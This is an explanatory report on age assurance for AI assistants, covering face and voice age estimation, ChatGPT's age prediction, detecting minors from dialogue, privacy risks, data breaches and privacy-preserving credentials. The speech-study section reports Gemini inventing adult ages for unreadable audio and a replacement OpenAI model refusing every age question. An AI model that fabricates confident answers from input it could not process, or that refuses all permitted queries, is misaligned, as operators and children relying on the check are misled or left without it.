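The software misses more minors in groups whose ages it tends to overestimate, and wrongly flags more adults in groups whose ages it tends to underestimate. Biometric Update reports that in the May 2026 results, Entrust's software wrongly failed 6.0% of women and 12.8% of men, so men were about twice as likely to need a second check.

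NIST doesn't measure differences by skin tone. Researchers often use the Fitzpatrick scale, but dermatologists designed it to describe how easily skin burns in the sun, and it doesn't measure pigmentation accurately. Judging skin tone from a photograph is also unreliable when the lighting and camera settings are unknown. Hanaoka and colleagues add that skin tone is only one of many features that may affect an age estimate, along with others such as cheekbones and eyebrows.

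They use region of birth as a stand-in for ethnicity and leave out countries with a lot of immigration from other continents, including the United States, Britain and France. The results show that ancestry can matter a great deal, but they don't show how much more often the software would misjudge a Black teenager than a white teenager when both were born in Chicago.

### What a laboratory test leaves out

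NIST tests only the age estimate, which is one part of an age check. The people in the photographs were cooperating with an official and had no reason to look older. Nobody was wearing make-up to fool the software, holding up a picture of an adult or trying again after failing. Hanaoka notes that companies usually also need to detect fake faces, which the evaluation does not cover.

The European Commission makes a similar distinction in its guidelines on protecting minors online. According to Lueks and colleagues, the guidelines distinguish accuracy from reliability, meaning that a method works under real conditions, and from robustness, meaning that minors can't easily get around it. NIST's figures are strong evidence on accuracy, but they probably overstate how well a method works when a determined 16-year-old makes several attempts to get around it.

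### Estimating age from speech

A spoken assistant can look for clues to age in the user's voice. Children have higher voices than adults and differ in how fast they speak, how clearly they pronounce words and which words they choose. People are fairly good at using these clues. *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety* (Stewart, Kraus and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which listeners heard isolated syllables from speakers aged 5 to 18 and estimated their ages with a mean absolute error of about 1.8 years.

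Stewart and colleagues tested whether general-purpose AI models that accept audio could judge a speaker's age from their voice. They used recordings of 28 American children aged 5 to 10 and 250 pupils aged roughly 8 to 11, in clips of about 6 or 30 seconds. They asked models from Google, OpenAI and Nvidia whether each speaker was over 13, whether they were over 18, and how old they were. They asked each question three times.

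Every child was under 13, so any "yes" was wrong. Between 2.5% and 42.5% of the usable answers put a child over 13, depending on the model and the recordings. The researchers set the highest tolerable rate at 5%, and only three of the twelve combinations of model and recordings met it. Every model that answered also judged some of the children to be over 18.

The models' estimates tended to rise with the children's real ages. But on one set of scripted clips, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had a mean absolute error of 1.5 years, larger than the 1.1 years that would have come from guessing "seven" for every child.

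Repeated attempts increase the risk of error. In a test with background noise, only 6.1% of Gemini's answers wrongly put a child over 13. But the researchers asked about each child 27 times, and Gemini gave at least one wrong answer for 68% of the children. The 68% figure is the relevant one for a product that lets users retry until they pass.

Models did even worse when given only transcripts of the 30-second clips. Gemini and OpenAI's GPT-4o each judged more than half of the 8- to 11-year-olds to be over 13. With the audio, the error rates were 11.6% for Gemini and 2.5% for OpenAI's audio model. Many voice products still convert speech to text before the language model receives it, which discards the sound of the child's voice.

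### Three failures without a warning

While running these tests, Stewart and colleagues came across three faults that could disable an age check without anyone noticing.

The first was in the software that sent recordings to Gemini. The software encoded each recording twice, so Gemini received an unreadable string of characters instead of a voice. Gemini still gave an age for 70 of 84 clips and described the children as having mature adult voices. Its estimates averaged 36.8 years, while the children's average age was 7.4. For one recording of a 7-year-old, the estimate was 48 with the faulty software and 7 after an update.

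The second fault arose when OpenAI retired its audio model in May 2026, midway through the study. The replacement refused to say whether a speaker was over 13 or over 18 on all 924 attempts at each question. A company running the product would block every child if it treated a refusal as a sign of a child, but would let every child through if it treated a refusal as a sign of an adult.

Third, the models gave contradictory answers. In 264 of 8,340 pairs of answers, a model classified a speaker as over 18 but not over 13. Nvidia's model answered "yes" when asked whether the speaker was over 13 for 39.5% of one set of clips, but estimated an age over 13 for only 8.9% of them.

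A simple fix for the contradictions is to treat a user as over 13 only when the yes-or-no answer and the estimated age agree. This reduced the error rate for audio to below 3% in ten of the twelve combinations, but in the worst case 23.6% of the children still got through on at least one of three attempts. The fix would have done little about the first fault, where the model did not process the child's voice, or the second, where it gave no answer.

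These results show that a company has to test the complete product, and test it again whenever the model or the software around it changes. They don't rule out age estimation from speech, because the researchers didn't test software built for the purpose and the models they used are no longer the newest. The recordings also included no teenagers or adults, so the study can't show how well a model separates a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old, and a model that always answered "no" would have got a perfect score.

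### The lines at 18 and 13

For an age limit of 18, a service can combine selfie and document checks. The selfie check quickly clears most people over 30 and stops most 14-year-olds. Anyone estimated to be below the buffer age can then use a document, which shows their exact age.

An 18-year-old without a passport or driving licence may be unable to get past a pass mark of 25. Lowering the pass mark to 18 would help many adults without documents, but it would also let through a large share of 17-year-olds.

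Combining face estimates with identity documents works less well at 13. Many children that age have no identity document, and OpenAI presents its Persona check mainly as a way for adults to show that they are 18 or over, so a check at 13 often has to rely on the face alone. Face estimates are off by fewer years for children than for adults, but a limit of 13 requires more precision because classmates may fall on opposite sides of it.

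The published results suggest that faces alone aren't enough to check age. Biometric Update's *Yoti trumpets NIST age estimation results and testing plans* reports that in October 2024 Yoti's program correctly placed 57% of 13- to 16-year-olds in that age range and wrongly placed 8.3% of 8- to 12-year-olds in it. The program's scores were among the best at the time, though newer programs may do better.

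A buffer age doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose, again for illustration, that errors at this age follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5 years. With a pass mark of 13, about 25% of children aged exactly 12 would pass. Raising the mark to 16 would cut that to about 0.4%, but it would also stop about 91% of 14-year-olds, who are allowed to use ChatGPT. A 22-year-old who was wrongly stopped could show a driving licence, but a 14-year-old without a passport would probably need a parent or a school to vouch for them.

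## Inferring age from conversations and account use

To decide whom to ask for a selfie or a document, companies rely on age inference, which draws on how people use their accounts.

### How ChatGPT's age prediction works

A user who gives an age between 13 and 17 at sign-up goes straight into ChatGPT's teen version, so OpenAI's age prediction matters mainly for people who gave an adult age. When the rollout began in January, OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) named four signals: how long the account has existed, the times of day it is usually active, patterns of use over time, and the user's stated age. OpenAI's current help page also lists the general topics a user talks about. The January list gave only examples, so OpenAI may have used topics from the start.

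None of these signals is strong evidence by itself, so a machine learning model combines them to estimate how likely the account is to belong to a minor.

OpenAI doesn't disclose how much each signal counts, but some invented numbers show how such an estimate could work. Suppose one account in ten belongs to a minor, so the odds that a user is a minor start at 1 to 9. The user asks about school subjects, which is five times as common among minors as among adults, so the odds rise to 5 to 9. The account is inactive during school hours, which is twice as common among minors, so the odds rise to 10 to 9, a probability of about 53%. But the user gave an adult birth date at sign-up, which adults do five times as often as minors, so the odds fall to 2 to 9, or about 18%. A real model would also have to allow for overlap between signals, since users who ask about homework are often the same ones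 who are at school all day.

ChatGPT switches to the teen version if the model estimates that the user may be under 18. OpenAI also applies this version when it isn't confident of the user's age, but it hasn't said what level of confidence it requires.

The account stays active, and the user gets an email and a prompt in ChatGPT to verify their age. The settings page shows whether ChatGPT treats the account as a minor's or an adult's, but the user can't edit the birth date there. Users can normally keep using the teen version without verifying their age. To leave it, they go through Persona's selfie or document check, though in Italy Persona may ask for both.

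In January, OpenAI promised users wrongly placed in the teen version that they would "always have a fast, simple way" to confirm their age. The current help page promises verification at any time only to adults whom an updated prediction has moved into the teen version. Others have to check whether the option is available for their account.

### The details from October 2026

OpenAI updated its help page on October 7, 2026. IT之家's *OpenAI为ChatGPT新增自动年龄检测，未满18岁用户将自动开启青少年模式* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, lists the signals on the updated page as topics, hours of use, how and how often the person uses the account, and the account's age. It adds that ChatGPT may class an account as a teenager's even if the user gave a birth date. The age prediction is an extra check and doesn't replace that date, according to الإمارات اليوم's *كيف يعرف "شات جي بي تي" عمر المستخدم* (2026), from an Emirati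 newspaper. So someone who claims to have been born in 1995 can still get the teen version.

The help page now also says predictions can change. An account that has been in the adult version for months can move to the teen version, and a teenager's account can move to the adult version.

A teenager may find the second kind of mistake awkward to correct. OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18* advises parents to have the teenager select "Verify age" in the settings. But according to the page on age prediction, that option doesn't appear in the age settings of accounts classed as adult. A teenager who knows that the verification page exists can also try opening it directly.

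### The missing error rates

OpenAI gives no error rate in either the January announcement or the current help page.

The only figure to emerge came from the press. In March 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the system had at times mistaken minors for adults in roughly 12% of cases, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* repeats the figure and gives OpenAI's response that its system meets industry standards and that no such system is foolproof.

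The 12% miss rate is hard to interpret. It may describe an early version of the model, and it isn't clear which minors it covers. If it includes teenagers who gave their true age, the rate among those who lied could be much higher. A miss rate also means little without the rate of misflagged adults, because a system that put everybody in the teen version would miss no minors. The Decoder reports that about 100 million under-18s use ChatGPT each week, so a 12% miss rate would mean about 12 million missed minors only if it applied to all of them.

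There is even less evidence on adults mistaken for minors. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults who were put in the teen version during the rollout and felt that getting out of it would invade their privacy. Their complaints show that the error happens, but not how often.

Even OpenAI may find the error rates hard to measure, because it would need a set of accounts whose owners' true ages it knows. Appeals won't provide one, since they come mostly from adults wrongly flagged as minors. OpenAI can easily find teenagers who give their real age, but the system has to catch the ones who don't, and they may use ChatGPT differently. A random sample of users willing to prove their age would be better, though a 14-year-old who gave a false birth date would have good reason to decline.

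### Why many flagged accounts belong to adults

Suppose again that an assistant has 1,000 accounts, 100 of which belong to minors. That share is close to ChatGPT's if we compare The Decoder's figure of 100 million minors with the Youth AI Safety Institute's figure of more than one billion weekly users. Suppose also that the system catches 80% of minors and wrongly flags 5% of adults as minors.

It then flags 80 minors and 45 adults, 125 accounts in all, and misses 20 minors. Adults own 36% of the flagged accounts, because they outnumber minors nine to one. In general:

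share of flagged accounts that belong to adults = (1 − p) × f / [p × c + (1 − p) × f]

where p is the share of all accounts that belong to minors, c is the share of minors the system catches and f is the share of adults it wrongly flags.

The relevant p is probably lower than the share of minors among all users, because no model is needed to identify teenagers who give their true age. If 50 of the 100 minors do so, the model has to find the other 50 among the remaining 950 accounts. With the same accuracy, it catches 40 of them and still flags 45 adults, so more than half of its flags are wrong.

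The table shows what happens when the company moves the cut-off score, or threshold, if minors' scores and adults' scores follow bell curves of the same width. It again assumes 1,000 accounts and 100 minors.

| Share of adults wrongly flagged | Minors caught | Minors missed | Adults flagged | Adults' share of flagged accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 56 | 44 | 9 | 14% |
| 5% | 80 | 20 | 45 | 36% |
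| 10% | 89 | 11 | 90 | 50% |
| 20% | 95 | 5 | 180 | 65% |

*Illustrative figures. The curves are set so that the system catches 80% of minors when it wrongly flags 5% of adults.*

Catching more minors means flagging more adults for each additional minor caught. Moving from the first row to the second catches 24 more minors and flags 36 more adults, or 1.5 adults per minor. The next step flags five more adults per additional minor, and the last flags 15. Only a better model or better signals can reduce both missed minors and wrongly flagged adults at once.

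The best threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error causes. If missing a minor causes harm M and misflagging an adult causes harm A, the company minimises total harm by flagging every account whose probability of belonging to a minor is above A / (A + M). If it considers missing a minor four times as bad as misflagging an adult, it should flag accounts above 20%. The account with the adult birth date in the earlier example, at 18%, is just below that threshold and would not be flagged.

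### What Anthropic, Google and Meta do with a flag

By the same reasoning, a company that locks out the users it flags should be more certain that a user is a minor than a company that adds filters. Anthropic, for example, announced in December 2025 that it would begin flagging suspected minors on Claude and deactivating their accounts, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic's New ID Checks for Claude Won't Save Fable 5*.

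Anthropic says it acts on "indicators of minor activity" but doesn't say what they are. Since July 8, 2026, its privacy policy has also allowed it to ask for proof of age or identity "in certain circumstances", which it doesn't explain either, according to Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use*.

Some secrecy about indicators is defensible, since a published list would tell a 15-year-old what to avoid, but this doesn't justify withholding error rates. Anthropic's *System trust reporting* lists 398,000 appeals against bans from January to June 2026, about 42,000 of which succeeded. These figures cover bans of every kind, including those for fraud or abuse, so they don't show how many adults Anthropic mistook for minors.

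Google's model, as Brooks described it, uses searches and YouTube viewing, so the company may have years of evidence before someone first uses Gemini. But a father whose children watch cartoons on his account could look younger than he is. Gemini adds filters for users flagged as minors but doesn't lock them out.

Meta estimates whether an Instagram or Facebook account belongs to a teenager and uses the same classification for Meta AI. An adult mistaken for a teenager therefore gets teen limits on both the assistant and the social media account.

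### Detecting a minor from the dialogue alone

Some chatbots, such as those that run inside another company's app, have no account history to infer age from. *Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a system could tell from a conversation alone that the speaker was under 18. Nobody in the test conversations stated an age or a school year, so the system had to combine hints such as a parent's rules, an exam or a rent payment.

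The researchers created 8,328 synthetic conversations in Chinese. About half were based on anonymised posts by people seeking psychological help, and the rest on topics from 24 school textbooks and 15 adult courses or examinations. The researchers deliberately made the adult conversations difficult to classify by including university students and young adults whose worries resembled a teenager's. They kept 1,665 conversations for the final test, split almost evenly between minors and adults.

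Their system uses an ordinary language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, inside a set of instructions and checks that they call a harness. One part of the harness decides whether the system should consider the speaker's age, since a passing mention of school doesn't justify profiling someone. When the researchers tested this part separately on 192 requests, it recognised 86% of those that called for an age judgement.

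To make the judgement, the harness retrieves up to three similar conversations from the training data and has the model identify which person each clue describes. For example, "My daughter has a maths test" is not evidence that the speaker is a child, and neither is a memory of school. The model must support its main clues with short quotations from the conversation before it returns a verdict and a confidence score.

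A second language model, DeepSeek-V3, read the system's errors and proposed changes to the harness. An automatic check accepted a change only if it improved at least one measure without making certain others worse. It accepted 11 of the 25 proposals.

In the final test, the system caught 90.4% of the minors, and 93.6% of the conversations it flagged were with minors. The same Gemini model with a carefully written prompt but no harness scored 88.2% and 83.2% on the same two measures. These figures imply that the harness cut the share of adults wrongly flagged from about 18% to about 6%, so it mainly helped adults. Average precision, which measures how well the confidence scores rank minors above adults (1 is perfect), rose from 0.88 to 0.96.

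In one experiment, removing the similar cases and other background information led to the same kind of tradeoff as changing the threshold. The system caught about 15 more minors in the test but wrongly flagged about 66 more adults.

The share of correct flags would be lower than 93.6% in a product with few minors. If 100 of 1,000 users were minors, a system that caught 90% of minors and wrongly flagged 6% of adults would flag 90 minors and 54 adults, so only 62.5% of its flags would be correct. The test score is much higher because half of the people in the test were minors.

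Zhang and colleagues also asked 50 adults aged 20 to 30 to judge 40 of the test conversations, most of them chosen to be difficult. The participants averaged 72.6% accuracy, but only 54.8% on the five borderline conversations. Three runs of the system on the same 40 scored 60%, 77.5% and 65%, so the average participant beat two of the three. A majority vote of the participants was right on 87% of the 38 conversations where the vote wasn't tied. Each conversation changes a score on the full 40 by 2.5 percentage points, so the ranking is uncertain. But the system clearly did much worse on these conversations than on the full test, where its accuracy was 92%.

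A more basic limitation is that the labels don't come from people of known age. In the textbook half, a conversation is labeled as a minor's because the software that wrote it started from a school syllabus. A system could do well by learning to recognize a language model's imitation of a teenager, and real teenagers may write differently. The researchers don't claim that their results carry over to a real platform or to other languages.

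Their system also answers "adult" when a conversation contains too little evidence, a choice that a company might want to reverse. OpenAI says it leans towards the teen version in such cases. They warn against using the output alone to trigger high-stakes automatic actions, and want human review and an appeal to be available in uncertain cases.

### A week of pretending to be 13

Testers for the Youth AI Safety Institute registered several ChatGPT accounts as belonging to 19-year-olds, then used them while posing as young adolescents. Over seven days, they entered about 1,000 different prompts in more than 160 new chats, during and after school hours.

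*OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Dupré, 2026) reported on the Institute's assessment on October 7, the day OpenAI updated its help page. The testers asked ChatGPT about the start of puberty, locker combinations, summer camps and middle-school homework, and they mentioned needing a parent's permission or a lift. Some said they were 13 and in middle school, and ChatGPT gave the right age in its replies. But no account moved to the teen version, and ChatGPT never asked the testers to verify their age.

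ChatGPT can address a user as a 13-year-old while OpenAI classes the account as an adult's, most likely because two separate systems are involved. The language model writes each reply from the text of the conversation, including a statement such as "I'm 13". Age prediction classifies the whole account from signals such as general topics and hours of use. Unless OpenAI has linked the two systems, the language model can use the stated age in its reply without changing the account's category.

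The "stated age" among OpenAI's signals may also mean the age given at sign-up. If so, the testers' stated age was 19 throughout, and an adult birth date could outweigh several signs of youth, as in the invented example above.

OpenAI has some reason not to infer a user's age from one sentence. An adult may type "I'm 13" while writing a story or trying out a lesson, or may have handed the phone to a child. Zhang and colleagues designed much of their harness to address this problem of identifying who is speaking. But if someone says over several days that they are 13 and brings middle-school homework, the evidence is much stronger. Mistaking an adult for a teen would also do fairly little harm, since the adult would keep a working account and could ask to verify their age. ChatGPT could even apply the teen limits to the conversation at once and leave the decision about the account's category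 for later.

The Institute points out that the mismatch could mislead parents. A mother who reads over her son's shoulder and sees ChatGPT tailor an answer to a 13-year-old may reasonably assume the teen protections are on.

### What simulated teenagers can show

The result seems inconsistent with OpenAI's promise to choose the safer version when in doubt. Perhaps the system had classified these users as adults with high confidence, or it had not yet made a prediction, or the promise covers fewer cases than it appears to, but an outside tester can't tell which.

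The test can't be used to estimate a miss rate, because the system classifies accounts and the 1,000 prompts came from only several of them. If there were five accounts, and the system normally caught 45% of such accounts within a week, the chance of it catching none of the five would still be about 5% (0.55⁵). A result of zero therefore makes a very high catch rate unlikely, but is consistent with a wide range of lower rates.

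The testers may also have unintentionally resembled adults. At least one account had a paid subscription, which is probably less common among 13-year-olds. And if the model relies heavily on account age and habits over time, seven days provided little data.

That last point is only a partial defence of OpenAI, because a real 13-year-old who signs up with a false birth date also starts with no account history. If the model takes a month to classify the child as a minor, the child has the adult version until then.

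A better test would use real accounts. Researchers could recruit families, confirm the ages of teenagers who had signed up as adults, and record whether and when each account moved to the teen version. They would also need adults whose use resembles a teenager's, such as teachers and first-year university students, to count how many are wrongly flagged as minors. The families would have to agree not to correct the birth dates during the study, which would deliberately leave some children in the adult version. An ethics board might therefore reasonably insist on a short study or on using only past records. OpenAI could supply those records without exposing any child to new risk, if the families consented.

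## What age checks cost in privacy, and how to lower the cost

What an age check costs in privacy depends on what the method collects, who holds the data and for how long.

### What the checking company collects and keeps

ChatGPT users who dispute their age do so through Persona. According to Persona's *Processor Privacy Policy* (2026), estimating age from a selfie uses face measurements that can't identify the person, but matching the selfie to a document requires measurements that can.

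Persona may also record the user's IP address, device type, how long the check takes and whether the user copies and pastes. Depending on the country, it can look people up with credit bureaus, utility companies and mobile phone operators. The policy covers every company that buys age checks from Persona, and any one check may need only some of this data.

By default, Persona deletes everything as soon as it has a result, but its customers can have it keep some data longer to investigate fraud. OpenAI promises that the document and selfie will be deleted within seven days, which is longer than Persona's default. OpenAI itself receives a birth date or age estimate, and its help page gives no deadline for deleting it.

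Anthropic has more access to the images. Besides the age check by Yoti, it runs an identity check through Persona, which can also lead to a ban for being under 18. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, Persona holds the document and selfie, but Anthropic can open the records on Persona's platform, for example to review an appeal. Anthropic also decides how long Persona keeps them, but the page doesn't give a number of days.

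Age inference doesn't require documents, so a 40-year-old who never disputes the system's estimate doesn't have to show a passport, but OpenAI's system keeps profiling how she uses ChatGPT. Lueks and colleagues worry that because inference probably improves with more data, it gives companies a reason to collect more and delete less.

OpenAI lets users object by email to how it uses their data for age prediction. Users can also stop the predictions by verifying their age, but this requires showing Persona their face or a document.

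### When documents leak

In October 2025 Discord, a chat platform, disclosed that hackers had obtained users' identity documents. The theft affected more than 70,000 people who had complied with Discord's age checks, according to *Discord distances itself from Peter Thiel–backed verification software* (Gioino, 2026). The hackers claimed to have more than 2.1 million photographs of documents. Discord blamed 5CA, a customer support contractor. According to Proton, a company that sells privacy software, 5CA said that hackers had not entered its systems and that it did not handle identity documents for Discord, but conceded that human error may have played a part.

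Discord said the theft affected only people who had contacted its support or safety teams. If so, the weak point was user support. AI assistants that check ages need user support too, because some adults will always fail the automatic check.

In February 2026, researchers found nearly 2,500 of Persona's files on the open internet. The files were program code, and Gioino reports no leak of users' documents. They showed that Persona offers 269 different checks, including searches of watchlists and of news coverage about terrorism and espionage. Persona's chief executive, Rick Song, replied that the code already runs on every user's device and that customers choose which checks they need. A company that only wants to know whether someone is 18 doesn't need most of these checks, but a ChatGPT user can't easily see which ones OpenAI has chosen.

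A far larger theft came to light on September 1, 2026. Krebs on Security (2026), a cybersecurity news site, reported that a criminal service was selling scans of more than 153 million American and Canadian driving licences. The site traced them to IDScan, a Louisiana company that checks documents for car rental firms, cannabis shops and other businesses. Online document checks collect the same kind of data, although IDScan doesn't handle the age checks for ChatGPT or Claude, and the scans the site traced came from in-person checks.

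IDScan later told Illinois authorities that the intruders had access from April to September 2 and that the theft affected 13 to 15 million people. Whittaker (2026), in *IDScan confirms hackers stole millions of driver's licenses during data breach*, points out that the company didn't explain how it reached that estimate. The estimate doesn't necessarily conflict with the hackers' figure of 153 million, which counts scans rather than people, because a cannabis shop may scan a regular customer many times. IDScan had published a first notice on its website on September 4 but instructed search engines not to list the page, according to Smalley (2026), in *IDScan confirms breach after hackers offer 153 million driver’s license scans*.

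The amount of data IDScan kept contributed a lot to the scale of the theft. Krebs on Security's *Lawmakers Probe Data Security at ID Verification Firms* (2026) quotes company documentation showing that IDScan stored all records by default and that customers on the cheapest plan couldn't change this. The stolen scan of the reporter's own licence was dated June 2025, when he rented a car. IDScan says the break-in began about ten months after that. Either the thieves got in earlier, as they claimed, or IDScan had kept the scan all that time.

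Deleting images quickly limits the damage from a break-in but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose a company checks a million documents a month. If it keeps each image for seven days, a thief who breaks in once can take about 230,000. If it keeps them for three years, the thief can take 36 million. But a thief who stays for five months and copies the new images every week gets more than five million even under the seven-day rule. The company can avoid that risk only if the images never leave users' phones.

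At least 27 US states have passed age-check laws for adult websites, but these laws do little to stop checking companies from keeping images of documents indefinitely, Craig Allen Keefner, an analyst who tracks the document-scanning industry, told Krebs on Security. Arizona's law is one of the few that clearly forbid it. Keefner's group examined the policies of 26 companies and found that ten published nothing about how long they keep the images. In November 2026, members of both houses of Congress wrote to five checking companies, including IDScan and Persona, to ask about their security and how long they keep data.

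### People who can't or won't take the check

Some adults have no document to show. Lueks and colleagues cite an estimate that 11% of American adults and 60% of Americans aged 15 to 19 have no driving licence or similar photo identification. Homeless people, migrants and foreign visitors are also less likely to have a document that a given check accepts. Anthropic's identity check does not accept temporary paper documents or digital ones, such as a driving licence stored on a phone.

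A face check doesn't require identity documents, but the user has to frame a selfie, which is harder for people who can't see the screen. On AppleVis, a forum for blind users of Apple products, Seamus reported in November 2026 that Yoti's app was accessible except for positioning the face (*Help with age verification*). The thread began with a question that seems to have been about Claude. One user's experience doesn't show how common the problem is.

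These exclusions matter less if users who fail the check still get a limited assistant, as with ChatGPT, than if they get none. Offering several kinds of check also helps, although Lueks and colleagues warn that this can give some users less privacy than others. For example, a citizen with a modern identity card might prove her age without revealing her name, while a foreign student has to upload a passport.

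Other people could pass the check but don't want to. A woman who asks ChatGPT how to leave a violent husband may have good reason to keep her name away from the conversation. If she uploads her driving licence, Persona learns her name and that she uses ChatGPT, but not what she asked. OpenAI has the conversation and her birth date, but doesn't receive the licence. Someone would need data from both companies, perhaps through a theft or a court order, to connect her name to the conversation. Persona's deletion of the licence image makes that harder.

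In a town of 20,000 people, anyone who knows a user's full birth date can often narrow the search to one or two residents, because there are about 29,000 possible birth dates for people aged up to 80. OpenAI needs to know only that the user is over 18, which would barely narrow the search.

Users may also hold back because they don't know who can see their information. The woman with the violent husband may close the window when she sees a request for her licence, without ever reading Persona's policy. That would be reasonable if she had read about IDScan, whose stolen records link names, addresses and photographs. Larry Baldwin, a researcher at the cybersecurity firm Cybera, told Krebs on Security that the theft endangers people fleeing domestic violence, because they can change their address but not their face.

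### What the March 2026 review found

Lueks and colleagues, a group of German computer scientists, lawyers and ethicists, compared age-check methods on effectiveness, side effects and public acceptance, and concluded that no current method does well on all three.

The paper rates age verification as highly effective but with serious side effects, mainly that it excludes people and reveals far more than their age. It rates face estimates as low to medium in effectiveness. Age inference is rated "low" in the text and "low-medium" in the summary table, which reflects how little data was available. Parental controls are rated as highly effective, with few side effects, when parents set them up properly, but many parents don't.

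The surveys in the review show that people support age checks more in principle than in practice. In a 2023 poll, 71% of American adults favoured making social media users verify their age, but in another poll that year, two-thirds were uncomfortable with uploading an identity document to a social media company. In a British poll, only 37% said they would show proof of age to use social media, and 19% to use a dating app.

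Age inference was the least popular method. In a 2024 Australian study, 16% of adults were comfortable with technology that tracks online activity to guess age, compared with 38% for a face scan or voice print. The most popular method was a digital token that confirms a person's age and reveals nothing else. The evidence on documents is unclear, because the review reports both that two-thirds of the Australians were comfortable showing an identity card and that they preferred face estimates to handing over a document. None of these surveys covered AI assistants, and users may feel differently about a system that reads their conversations instead of their browsing histories.

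Lueks and colleagues base the review's main recommendation on how easily minors can get around every method. An adult can complete the check for a child, and a virtual private network (VPN) can make a device appear to be in a country without age checks. Since strict methods don't prevent this, the reviewers think a slightly less reliable method with far fewer side effects is better. They prefer parental controls on the child's device, then age checks that run on the device itself, then digital credentials with strong privacy protection. They advise against having an outside company check the user's age at the moment of access, because that company learns which service the person is using. ChatGPT and Claude currently use checks of this kind. The reviewers object less to age inference when the service does it with its own data.

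This argument is somewhat weaker for assistants than for the pornography sites and social networks that the review mostly discusses. A VPN gets around a rule that applies in one country, but it doesn't help much when a company applies the same rule almost everywhere, as Anthropic does with its minimum age of 18. But help from an adult works in any country, and a teenager can also switch to another chatbot.

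### An age range from the phone or app store

Users can reveal less if their phone sends the assistant only an age range. According to Apple's *Age Range for Apps & Privacy*, the phone uses the birth date on the user's Apple account. An app specifies age ranges, and the phone sends back the one that includes the user's age. For example, if an assistant specifies limits at 13 and 18, a 15-year-old's phone sends "13 to 17". Users can set the phone to prompt them before sharing the range or to share it every time.

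The app gets no passport, face or birth date, and no new company gets involved. But if an app checked every day, the answer would change on the user's 18th birthday, revealing the exact birth date unless the phone delayed the change.

Google has a similar system for Android phones. The *Play Age Signals API (beta) overview* describes it as a way for a running app to query the Google Play store. Age Signals and Apple's feature both depend on the age in the account. If a father set up his daughter's phone with his own account, every app that checks her age will receive a signal that she is an adult.

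New laws are the main reason these systems are spreading. Loeb & Loeb's *App Store Age Verification Laws Trigger New Federal and State Children’s Privacy* (2025), by an American law firm, lists four state laws:

| State | Law | Start date set by the law | What happened or comes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | App Store Accountability Act | January 1, 2026 | A court issued a preliminary injunction, and Google paused live answers from its system |
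| Utah | App Store Accountability Act | May 7, 2026 | Google listed the date as unchanged after the Texas ruling |
| Louisiana | App Store Accountability Act | July 1, 2026 | Google listed the date as unchanged after the Texas ruling |
| California | Digital Age Assurance Act (AB 1043) | January 1, 2027 | Begins in less than a month |

California's law is the least demanding of the four. It requires the operating system to ask for the user's age when someone sets up an account, which amounts to self-declaration, though a parent may enter the birth date. According to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, it doesn't require app stores to get a parent's consent. The other three laws require that consent and don't accept blanket permission.

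Google said it would require only new users of its store in the affected states to verify their age or have a parent supervise the account. A 16-year-old who had registered as an adult a year earlier would therefore not have to do anything. Anthropic is extending the Claude app's use of store signals to more states in stages.

Since February 24, 2026, Apple has also blocked people in Australia, Brazil and Singapore from downloading apps rated 18+ until it confirms that they are adults, according to Engadget's *Apple introduces age verification for apps in Utah, Louisiana and Australia*. Apple warned developers that they may still have to check ages themselves.

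App-store signals leave a large gap because assistants also run in web browsers. A 15-year-old blocked from the Claude app can open the website on a school laptop. California's rule for operating systems could narrow the gap by covering computers as well as phones, but it would also apply to free systems such as Linux, which volunteers maintain. Lueks and colleagues fear that such rules could burden small developers and give Apple and Google even more control.

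### A credential that proves only one fact

A digital credential is harder to falsify than a signal from the phone, and it can reveal even less. An issuer, such as a government office or a bank, confirms the user's birth date and signs a digital statement of it, which is stored in a wallet app on the user's phone. When an assistant requests proof that the user is an adult, the wallet sends it, and the assistant checks it with the issuer's public key, a number anyone can use to test whether the issuer's signature is genuine.

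Lueks and colleagues list three properties the system needs to protect privacy. Selective disclosure lets the wallet reveal one fact, such as "over 18", while hiding the name and birth date. Issuer unlinkability prevents the issuer from finding out where the user shows the credential. Verifier unlinkability prevents a service from using the proofs to recognise a returning visitor.

A simplified scheme shows how someone can prove they are over 18 without giving their age. It uses a hash function, a calculation that is easy to do but practically impossible to reverse. For a 34-year-old woman, the issuer picks a secret number s and applies the hash function H to it 34 times. It signs the result and gives her wallet both the secret and the signed result. To prove that she is at least 18, the wallet applies H to the secret 16 times and sends the outcome along with the signed result. The assistant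 applies H another 18 times and checks that the two match:

H¹⁸(H¹⁶(s)) = H³⁴(s)

The assistant can't tell whether an adult user is 34 or 64. A 17-year-old's signed result is only 17 hash steps from the secret, so the wallet can't produce a number 18 steps back without reversing the hash function.

This scheme provides selective disclosure but not unlinkability. The signed result is the same every time, so two services could compare records and discover that they share a visitor. If they showed the signed result to the issuer, the issuer could identify the visitor.

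A zero-knowledge proof solves this by keeping the signed statement hidden as well. The wallet proves that the following is true without revealing the birth date or the signature:

"I know a birth date d and the issuer's valid signature on d, and d is at least 18 years ago."

The wallet mixes new random numbers into each proof, so two proofs from the same person look unrelated. Cryptographers have had practical designs for credentials that work this way since the early 2000s.

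A simpler alternative is for the issuer to give the wallet a batch of single-use vouchers, each with a serial number and the statement "the holder is over 18". Services can't link two visits if the wallet never reuses a voucher. But the issuer may know which serial numbers it gave to whom, so a service could learn a user's name by passing the number to the issuer.

| Method | What the checker or issuer learns | What the assistant learns |
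|---|---|---|
| Document sent to Persona for ChatGPT | Name, document, face, and that the person uses ChatGPT | Birth date or age estimate |
| Single-use vouchers | Identity when it issues the vouchers; also where the person used one, if a service shares the serial number | Over 18 |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Identity when it issues the credential | Over 18 |

### The European Union's age-verification app

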